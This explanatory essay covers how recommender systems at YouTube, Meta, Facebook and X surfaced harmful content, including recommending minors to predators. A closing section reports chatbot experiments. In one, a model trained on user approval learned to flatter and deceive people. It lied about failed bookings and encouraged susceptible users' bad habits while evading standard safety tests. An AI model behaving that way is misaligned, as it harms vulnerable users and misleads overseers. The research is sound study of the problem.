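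Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch were studying YouTube's influence in Brazil when they came across a pattern in its recommendations. According to Gizmodo, their server followed recommendations thousands of times and mapped the connections. In *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) report that the recommendations had created a community of sexually suggestive channels, and that following the recommendations further led to videos of minors.

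Such a map shows that YouTube connected the videos, but not how many people followed the connections or why. Outsiders also could not tell how many of the 400,000 views came from people with a sexual interest in children. In the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids’ videos to pedophiles* (2019), Kaiser stresses that the viewer always decides what to click, while the algorithm makes it easier to go on. That division of responsibility leaves out the family, who chose neither the recommendation nor the audience and were harmed even if the recommender gave viewers exactly what they wanted.

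The connections between some of the videos disappeared soon after the newspaper contacted YouTube, which said routine adjustments were the probable cause. YouTube announced in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019) that it was limiting recommendations of videos that showed minors in risky situations, as it already did with borderline content. It had applied the change to tens of millions of videos. That figure measures only the effort, so it cannot show whether the group dissolved or just shrank.

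YouTube's fix also labels the videos, although the problem was who watched them. A classifier has to identify which home videos might attract pedophiles, and it will miss some. YouTube could avoid that problem by not recommending videos of children at all, but it refused because this would hurt family vloggers, according to MIT Technology Review's *YouTube’s algorithms make it easier for pedophiles to find more videos* (2019). Even if YouTube had not foreseen the original problem, from then on it was knowingly accepting some risk to children to protect those creators' audiences.

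YouTube had also been warned. KTVU's *YouTube updates policy to ban unaccompanied kids from live-streaming* cites a February 2019 Wired report about predatory comments on videos with tens of millions of views. Disney, Nestlé and other companies then withdrew advertising, and YouTube turned off comments on many videos of children. An obvious next question was how the commenters had found those videos. The pattern might count as unforeseen before February, but the public record does not show that YouTube had examined it by June.

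### Account suggestions on Instagram

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, working with researchers at Stanford University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported that Instagram's recommendations helped connect accounts advertising child abuse material with people looking for it. The recommendations used ordinary signals, namely what an account viewed and whom it followed. Test accounts that showed an interest in this network soon received suggestions for more accounts in it.

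The Stanford team found 405 accounts on Instagram that appeared to sell such material, and 128 on Twitter. Twitter had far fewer users, so the raw counts don't show that Instagram was worse. But the team also found that Twitter recommended such accounts less and removed them faster. If so, the network's reach depended on how each company built and policed its service, as well as on demand.

Meta responded by setting up a task force and restricting thousands of search tags. It said it had already broken up 27 such networks in two years, and it acknowledged a fault in its handling of user reports. The company therefore knew about the networks, but it had apparently not dealt with its own software's part in reconnecting them. About five months later, the Journal and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran further tests and found that Meta's systems were still recommending this kind of content.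 Removing accounts doesn't remove the association the software has learned between the people who looked for them, so replacement accounts can reach the same audience.

### What the New Mexico case established

A lawsuit can force a company to produce its own measurements of what happened to real users, which journalists' test accounts can't show. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The court had told jurors to count only people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been, so the total is not a count of exploited children.

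A second trial, without a jury, examined the platforms' effects. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta's systems recommended vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to children, when the systems predicted that this would lead to engagement. The judgment cites internal tests from June 2019 in which people who followed minors' accounts were recommended similar accounts. Of the people Instagram recommended to suspected groomers, 26 per cent were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that "People You May Know" was responsible for 80 per cent of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

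The chat message is weak evidence because it includes no method and no estimate of how many of those connections would have formed anyway. The 26 per cent figure also needs a baseline. Bloomberg reported one in 2025 from an internal document shown at a federal antitrust trial of Meta. In that document, minors made up 27 per cent of the accounts recommended to suspected groomers, compared with 7 per cent of those recommended to adults in general. An account recommended to a suspected groomer was therefore nearly four times as likely to belong to a minor.

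Much of the difference presumably comes from the accounts the groomers already followed. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that a product good at connecting people with their interests will be equally good at it when the interest is little girls. As with the family videos, the adult's preference explains the recommendation but does not excuse it. After the 2019 tests, Meta could no longer call the pattern unforeseen.

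Biedscheid held Meta only partly responsible. The judgment notes that criminals who commit sextortion, threatening to publish intimate images, mainly use Snapchat, and that Meta greatly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that Meta argued it had not interfered with any public right and that young people in the state also used other platforms. Biedscheid still found that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large, but took the other companies' share of responsibility into account when setting the payment. Meta must put $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention.

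Judge Biedscheid declined to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms. He thought the state's requests were too vague and would probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But the judgment forbids Meta to recommend an account belonging to anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Meta could comply by filtering the suggestions after its model has ranked them. The model could still learn that certain adults respond to children's accounts, but the filter would remove the prohibited suggestions before those adults saw them.

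Such a rule has a big advantage over attempts to remove politics from an embedding, because nobody has to identify the people with the harmful interest. Meta only needs to know who is under 18, but it often doesn't, since adults can claim to be teenagers and children can claim to be adults. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented the court from ordering Meta to collect the data needed for stricter checks.

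The orders apply only to accounts in New Mexico and last five years. Meta said it would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). If the company posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal. Torrez expects the appeal process to take months or even years, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

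Two larger sums are easy to confuse with the one in this case. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion in a separate New Mexico case. It also reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle a child-safety suit by California and other states. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what the recommendations did, so it adds little evidence about them.

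### How far such cases generalise

None of the outside investigations can establish how common its pattern was. A harmful group might form around one account in 100 on one platform and one in 100,000 on another. A reporter who set up an account to resemble the group's members could get the same alarming result on both. The published story would be accurate in either case, but a regulator couldn't learn from it which platform had the bigger problem.

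Company statistics may not reveal these patterns. Meta publishes estimates of how much content breaks its rules, but Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that these estimates measure the company's own ability to detect problems. A group of innocent family videos would not appear in them, because none of the videos breaks a rule.

Reporters also learn mainly of patterns that the people affected can notice. The mother in Brazil was frightened by the number of views, and the sex worker recognised her clients. If a recommender had grouped people who were unusually easy to defraud, each would see only tempting offers and have no reason to suspect that similar people were getting the same ones. Published cases may therefore make familiar problems look more common than they are and omit other kinds entirely.

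Chance plays a large part in what comes to light, as it did with YouTube. In April 2025, staff at the campaign group Global Witness were working on something else when they noticed sexualised search suggestions on TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They told TikTok, so the company knew what to check, and it said it had acted. But the group's tests that summer found such suggestions again, some of them on accounts that had never searched for anything. The system had no search history to learn from on those accounts, so it must have relied on other people's behaviour or on a default, and the tests could not show which.

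Researchers would need a random sample of accounts, and a record of what the platform recommended to each, to find out how often such patterns arise. The New Mexico judgment helps a little by requiring Meta to keep its research library open and letting university boards, instead of Meta, decide who may use it. But the library consists mainly of public posts, which don't show which accounts Instagram suggested to each user.

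## Company documents, source code and past attempts to change ranking

Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering at Facebook, said in 2021 that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful. That could mean nobody can fully control what such a system promotes, or only that nobody has tried hard enough. Leaks and lawsuits have since revealed some of what the companies' own staff expected, measured and proposed, and X has published much of its code. Outsiders therefore no longer have to rely only on press statements to test the claim.

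### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that the change was also a response to falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff never worked out why, but they feared that users might eventually stop using the site.

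The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment or any other reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, according to an account of the documents carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The survey therefore supports the multipliers better than the decision to make a substantial comment worth 30 likes.

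In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive material. He cited, among other examples, a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If all of these had counted at the full rate, they would have earned as many points as 870,000 likes, though many commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for publishing the list or arguing with each other about race.

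Facebook's researchers heard much the same from politicians. Two of the researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to go from 50 per cent negative posts to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Outside the company, Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen after the ranking change and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

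These accounts are some of the most direct evidence that posters adapt when a whole platform changes its ranking, which the randomised trials could not test. But the sources had an interest in blaming Facebook. Political parties could use it to excuse their own negative campaigning, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish pages about public affairs. That rise covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so it began before the ranking change and during a political crisis.

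Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the company's data scientists had made the narrower claim that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Yet in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, which the comment count did not reflect.

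### The fixes Facebook adopted, limited or refused

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Later work focused on a part of the ranking formula called downstream interaction, which raised a post's score if the model predicted comments and shares from people further along the chain of reshares.

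Suppose post A has a predicted score of 20 points from the person reading it and 40 from people further downstream, while post B has 30 and 5. B would rank first, 30 to 20, if only the reader's points counted. Adding the downstream points puts A first, 60 to 35, even though the reader would rather interact with B.

In early tests, reducing this part of the formula for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced the interaction measure. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the company now believed that the drawbacks of engagement measures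 outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects.

In 2020, Facebook also cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan suspects that this second change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments. This remains a guess because no internal measurement of the result has become public, but a former social media producer at Fox News has described posting divisive material to get comments.

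The history of the angry emoji is better documented. For the Washington Post, Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, pieced together how its value changed:

| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

In 2017 the company told a reporter that reactions counted just "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged users to click the angry face to show they disliked something. Users who did so added points to the posts they disliked, which made similar posts more likely to appear.

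Staff had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might bring in more spam and abuse. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts, low-quality news and health misinformation. A proposal that July would have cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Managers stopped it shortly before its planned worldwide launch. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions. Others had argued that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

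After Facebook set the weight of the angry emoji to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Activity on the site did not change. The same round of changes raised the value of "love" and "sad" reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes, so the angry emoji's new weight may not account for all of the improvement. The published accounts give no figures for how much the harmful content fell.

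Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even at five points each, the angry clicks would have been worth only about 3 per cent as much as the likes. But the weight could make a large difference to a single post. A post with 100 likes and 100 angry reactions scores 600 with the 2017 weight and 100 with the final one.

### Engagement near the forbidden line

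Zuckerberg offered a general explanation for such problems in a November 2018 note, a copy of which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released. Facebook's research suggested that the closer content comes to what the rules forbid, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. He said this held wherever the company drew the line, and for revealing photographs and offensive posts as well as news. He thought it might also apply to the groups people join and the pages they follow.

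This could happen in at least two ways. Engagement may keep rising as posts get more provocative, so wherever Facebook sets the cutoff, the most engaging posts left will be the ones just below it. Or people may be drawn to material because it is nearly forbidden, in which case the peak would move whenever the rule moved. A stricter rule would lower the peak under the first explanation but might only shift it under the second. Zuckerberg's note included a sketch of the curve, but not the data that would help to choose between the two explanations.

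The feed may also have raised the curve. If Facebook mostly showed posts that came close to breaking its rules to users who had responded to such posts before, engagement per view would be higher than among randomly chosen users. A company could check this by showing the same posts to a random group.

Zuckerberg concluded that moving the line between allowed and prohibited posts would not solve the problem, because posters would still gain by going as close to it as they could. Instead, Facebook would demote posts more heavily the closer they came to the line. This removes the incentive only if the loss of views outweighs the higher engagement per view. If an ordinary post gets 5 responses per 100 views and a borderline post gets 15, halving the borderline post's views still leaves it with 7.5 responses for every 5 the ordinary post gets. Its views would have to fall by more than two-thirds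 before the ordinary post got more responses.

A graded penalty also needs software that can tell how close a post is to the line, which is harder than telling whether it crosses the line. In the same note, Zuckerberg said that Facebook's human reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. He reported that, of the content Facebook removed, software found 96 per cent of the nudity and 52 per cent of the hate speech before anyone complained. The hate speech figure doesn't count posts that neither the software nor a user reported.

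Still, the note is evidence against a strong version of the claim that operators can't control what they surface. Zuckerberg described the pattern as a "basic incentive problem" that the company could address, and said it had already changed how it distributed some borderline photographs. By the end of 2018 Facebook knew about the general pattern, though it may not have known about particular posts.

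### When demotion fails

Demoting a post may not move it down the feed, even when the post has been correctly identified. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred points, while a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion left the post with 500 million, which still put it at the top of the feed. One employee called it a "scary thought" that demotions of civic content weren't working.

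The teams responsible for boosts and demotions could each have done their job properly and still have produced this result. Facebook wanted people to stream live video, so at one time it boosted live videos to as much as 600 times their ordinary value. According to documents, this caused several low-quality videos to spread rapidly. The company capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

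According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. The feed was failing to demote posts from people whom fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30 per cent. The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge faded within weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the 2021 surge. It also affected the demotion of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

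The internal report estimated that the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks, which doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Meta confirmed the fault but described the effects as small, temporary increases on five occasions, and TechHQ (2022) quotes its complaint that the coverage had "vastly overstated" them. Neither side has published the underlying numbers. If demotion normally halved views of the affected posts, a complete failure would have doubled them. A rise of 30 per cent therefore means either that demotion failed only some of the time or that it normally removed less than a quarter of the views.

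Facebook's engineers wanted the demotions to work, knew that they weren't working, and needed about five months to find out why. That shows a real limit to their control. But one fault can't support the conclusion in Carpenter's (2022) headline, *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, since every large piece of software has faults.

Something similar happened on Instagram in late February 2025, when Reels, its feed of short videos, suddenly began showing graphic violence to users in several countries, including some who had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error, but didn't explain the error. Seven weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had announced looser enforcement of several content rules (Hendrix, 2025). The timing alone doesn't establish a connection, and outsiders can't confirm one or rule it out without an explanation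 from Meta.

### Losing track of the data

To keep a trait such as religion out of a model, a company first has to know which of its data record that trait and which systems use them. In 2021 privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team warned that the company often didn't know this. In their memo, which Vice published the following year, they compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. They wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose. Information Age reported that the engineers wanted "closed form systems", in which staff could list every type of data and every use.

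In one known case, people gave Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the company also used those numbers for advertising and for "People You May Know", the feature that revealed clients and patients to one another. Facebook eventually stopped after outside researchers and Gizmodo caught it.

Facebook denied that the memo showed a failure to comply with privacy law, and said the engineers had left out its existing processes and controls. But two employees Facebook made available to Vice acknowledged that the company did not have technical control over every piece of data. They said that when a user opted out of certain advertising uses, a marker travelled with the data to prevent those uses.

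The memo is about advertising and privacy law, and was written to make a case for investment. It doesn't suggest that an engineer couldn't lower the weight on comments. It is more relevant to patterns that a model learns without anyone specifying them. Even there, perfect records would solve only part of the problem, because an embedding can recover a trait from behaviour even if nobody supplies it. The memo also says that Facebook had built its systems "with open borders". If so, the company couldn't trace its data in 2021 because of design choices it had made years before. A former employee told Vice that this ignorance was also convenient, since the company could plausibly say it didn't know what it held.

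### What X's published code reveals

X is the only major social network to have published much of its ranking code. It first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In January 2026 it published the code for a new system, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release it within a week and update it every month, PPC Land reported.

| | 2023 release, updated in 2025 | 2026 release |
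|---|---|---|
| How predictions become a score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |
| Weights | Published separately from the main code | Missing in January, published in August |
| Ranking model | Code for training it | Code, plus a small trained model from May |
| Hand-written rules | Many | Mostly gone, according to X |
| Safety classifiers | Training code mostly missing | Some code added in May |
| Users' behaviour | Missing | Missing |

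The code Twitter released in 2023 was most informative about rules that people had written. It showed that paying subscribers got a boost, which according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics could double their scores among people who didn't follow them and quadruple them among those who did. Narayanan warned, in an essay on the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this does not mean two or four times the audience, because a higher score affects reach only through how users respond. The code also counted how often the feed served tweets from Democrats, Republicans and Musk, among others. Twitter deleted that part almost at once. The counting did not boost anyone's tweets, and a company would need such a count to check its ranking for bias.

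Narayanan thought the published weights were more important than the code. Engineers store the weights separately from the code because they change them often. The trained models were not released, because that would have violated users' privacy. Without the models, nobody outside the company could work out why the feed had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined this codebase after X updated it in 2025. Its roughouly 615,000 lines were too many to read in full, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code that produced it. They found 13 places where working code relied on something X hadn't released. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number with a private setting, so the code doesn't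 show how much X actually lowers them. Elsewhere, the code shows that Grok, X's language model, labels posts, but not what instructions it follows.

The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the current system never runs. Anyone who assumed that all the released code was in use would have been studying parts of a feed that no longer existed. Outsiders also can't confirm, however carefully they read the published code, that it is what X runs.

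X (2026) says in its release notes that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb from the 2026 system. A transformer, the type of model behind modern language models, now uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict 15 possible responses to each post. Reports, mutes and blocks count negatively in the weighted sum of these predictions.

One of the 15 predictions is how likely the user is to dwell on a post. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 appeared not to use this prediction, and Narayanan welcomed its absence because people linger over things they would never share. Including it now matters for hostile content, but how much depends on its weight and on what the model has learned about which users linger over which posts.

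The code has come with a small trained model since May 2026, so outsiders can run the whole process. They can use it to check how the parts fit together, but they can learn much less from it about what X's users see, since the model that X uses may have learned different things from different data. Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

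In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the German researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that preferences once visible in the code now sit inside the trained model. He says that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour the right, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The shift from code to model follows from the design, but the code can't show whether the model favours the right, because it would look the same whichever side drew more replies. That takes evidence from feeds, such as the trial in which switching on X's ranking moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, though even that trial couldn't identify the cause. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls both releases of X's code "redacted" and worries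 that they give the false impression that outsiders could use them for an audit.

The change of design also affects what X's engineers can do. In 2023 they could delete a rule they disliked, but in 2026 there may be no such line of code, so they would have to change the weights, the training data or the filters that run afterwards. X made such a change when it lowered the weight on replies.

### Three attempts at control

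In January 2019 YouTube began to limit recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation. Human evaluators judged sample videos, and the company trained software on their judgements to find similar ones. YouTube left the videos on the site, where people could still search for them or subscribe to the channels. It later reported a 70 per cent fall in the time American viewers spent watching this content through recommendations of channels they didn't subscribe to. People who already subscribed to such a channel might have noticed no difference. The figure also depends on YouTube's own definition of borderline, which outsiders could not apply.

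Even with those reservations, the episode suggests that a company can do a good deal to change what its recommender promotes. YouTube targeted a kind of material that had been adding to its viewing time and, by its own measure, cut the part of that viewing that came from recommendations by more than half within a year.

Users have far less control. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a test of YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 22,000 volunteers. Its browser extension added a button for rejecting a video and randomly varied which signal, if any, the click sent to YouTube. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos, compared with a group whose clicks sent nothing. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent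 and "not interested" 11 per cent.

YouTube objected that its controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This criticism of the measure is fair, since someone who rejects one video about a war may still want news of the war. But it doesn't explain why the two buttons that seem to express dislike most plainly had the least effect. The company could ask users whether they object to the video, the channel or the subject, and then act on the answer. The buttons are therefore weak partly because of how much YouTube decided a click should count, and partly because it is unclear what a click means.

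The European Commission has concentrated on design instead of content. In February 2026 it published preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large platforms, through features that encourage compulsive use, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also found TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and suggested that the company switch off endless scrolling after a while and introduce effective breaks. TikTok called the findings false and said it would contest them. Preliminary findings are allegations, which TikTok can answer before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

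TikTok could comply with most of this without identifying any harmful videos. The operator alone decides whether a feed has an end, so imperfect classifiers and unforeseen patterns are no defence. But breaks would reduce how much people watch without necessarily changing what the system selects for them, and the Commission has not shown how much either change would reduce harm.

### Unable or unwilling

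Former employees have accused the companies of knowing what to do and choosing not to do it. In March 2026 the BBC reported that, according to a Meta engineer, senior management had given instructions to allow more harmful content, including conspiracy theories, into feeds to compete with TikTok. The News International's *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war* (2026) summarises the report. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company had launched Reels in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. He shared internal research showing that bullying and harassment were 75 per cent more common on Reels than in Instagram's main feed, hate speech was 19 per cent more common, and violence or incitement was 7 per cent more common.

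Meta denied the allegations and pointed to its protections for teenagers. A whistleblower accused TikTok of putting politicians' cases ahead of reports about child safety, and TikTok called the claims against it fabricated. That allegation is about how staff prioritise complaints, so it is weak evidence about ranking. Motyl's percentages concern the feed, but they lack a baseline. A 75 per cent increase could be from 4 cases in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000, or from 400 to 700. Reels also shows people more videos from strangers, so some of the difference might have remained under any ranking. The engineer's account would be more serious if other records confirmed it, because it describes an instruction rather than an oversight.

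"We couldn't control it" can refer to at least five problems: unmeasured patterns, ambiguous signals, interacting components, imperfect detection and commercial choice. Some of these excuse an operator more than others.

Companies cannot correct a pattern that nobody has measured, and some patterns take a long time to appear. Narayanan describes a test in which Facebook sent people more notifications. Engagement rose at first, but over a year it fell. Most experiments end much sooner, and if this one had, staff would have recorded a success. Once a company has tested for a pattern, as Meta did in June 2019 for its recommendations to suspected groomers, it can no longer honestly claim ignorance.

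Ambiguous signals remain a problem because changing the weight on comments affects quarrels and other conversations alike. Operators can limit the damage by ignoring a signal where it is known to mislead, as Facebook eventually did with the angry reaction, or by asking people what they meant, although survey answers are scarce.

The 2022 fault is the best evidence that people trying to control a ranking system can lose control of it when its components interact. A company that adds boosts, demotions and exceptions for years will eventually have a system whose behaviour no single employee can predict. It can still watch for sudden changes in that behaviour, reverse recent modifications and limit every score. Leaving scores unlimited was a failure of ordinary engineering, and it doesn't show that ranking can't be controlled.

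An imperfect classifier will demote some innocent posts, miss some borderline ones, or both, and a person has to choose the balance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are borderline, and the classifier correctly labels about 90 per cent of them and about 90 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 borderline posts and 990 innocent ones, so eleven out of every twelve demotions are mistakes. If the operator demotes only the posts the classifier is nearly certain about, it may spare almost all the innocent posts but miss half of the borderline ones. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta had been making "too many mistakes" and engaging in "too much censorship", and the company moved towards accepting more missed posts.

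Commercial choice is easiest to identify when a fix works and the company weakens it because engagement falls. Facebook trained a model on users' judgements of which posts were "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often. According to Narayanan, the company then used a weaker version. Together with Zuckerberg's condition for limiting reshares, this is strong evidence that Facebook could have reduced harmful material further but chose not to because it would have lost engagement.

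Facebook took 14 months from the first proposal to set the angry reaction's weight to zero, yet the change had no measurable effect on activity, so profit doesn't explain every delay. Narayanan attributes much of this reluctance to a belief among engineers that ranking should be neutral and that the algorithm is the best guide to what people want. Staff who held that belief would have seen a lower weight for anger as taking sides. But Facebook had also chosen the original weight of five, partly to encourage people to use a new feature.

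## Laboratory experiments on language models trained for approval

Facebook's staff had to work out afterward how giving the angry reaction a weight of five had affected the feed. Researchers who study chatbots can choose such a weight themselves, train a model with it and compare the result with an otherwise identical model. Companies usually refine the language models behind chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader is often another model that predicts how people would rate a reply. If those people are the chatbot's users, a thumbs-up plays the same role as a like in a feed and is just as rough a proxy.

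Some early chatbots worked much like ranked feeds. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes one that drafted several replies to each message, scored them with a model meant to raise engagement, and sent only the top one. Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes what the chatbot writes.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has tested training for approval on real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) adopted the idea of learning from such reactions from recommender systems. They used a million past replies to train a model to predict hearts, then made that prediction one of three training goals for the chatbot, alongside helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Three versions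 of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight on hearts, each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a latent pattern that is unusually easy to see. Users often give a heart as they leave, so past replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts learned this pattern and began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes turn after turn.

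The farewells can't explain much of the gain, though. If the extra farewells also earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would have added only about 2 percentage points of the 28 per cent gain. The rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The gain was also only 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. The test shows that the chatbot got better at earning hearts, but gives little evidence of what users thought of the other 99.9 per cent of its replies.

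### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot practise harmful advice on real people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, therefore simulated the users. Their procedure was a loop:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, talks to thousands of invented users.
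2. Another language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, and the cycle starts again.

The invented users wanted support with problems such as gambling or drinking, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or a view on politics. At first, harmful replies could earn good ratings from all of them, and the model became harmful within a few rounds. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to do it unnoticed. When the booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through or tried to talk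 them out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward encouragement of their bad habits. The model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. It could tell them apart because it saw a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent. In a further test, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to use that too, because the colour only had to predict the response, as with the camp dimension in the table of follows.

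An operator could easily miss a model telling susceptible users what they want to hear. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 out of 10, while the susceptible 2 per cent rate it 3 and would rate encouragement 9. If everyone gets sound advice, the average rating is 7.90. If the susceptible users get encouragement instead, the average is 8.02, which would look like a slight improvement on a chart of user satisfaction.

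Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behavior too, presumably because they contain few conversations like the ones in which the model misbehaved. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy-style conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the remaining harm harder to detect with those tests.

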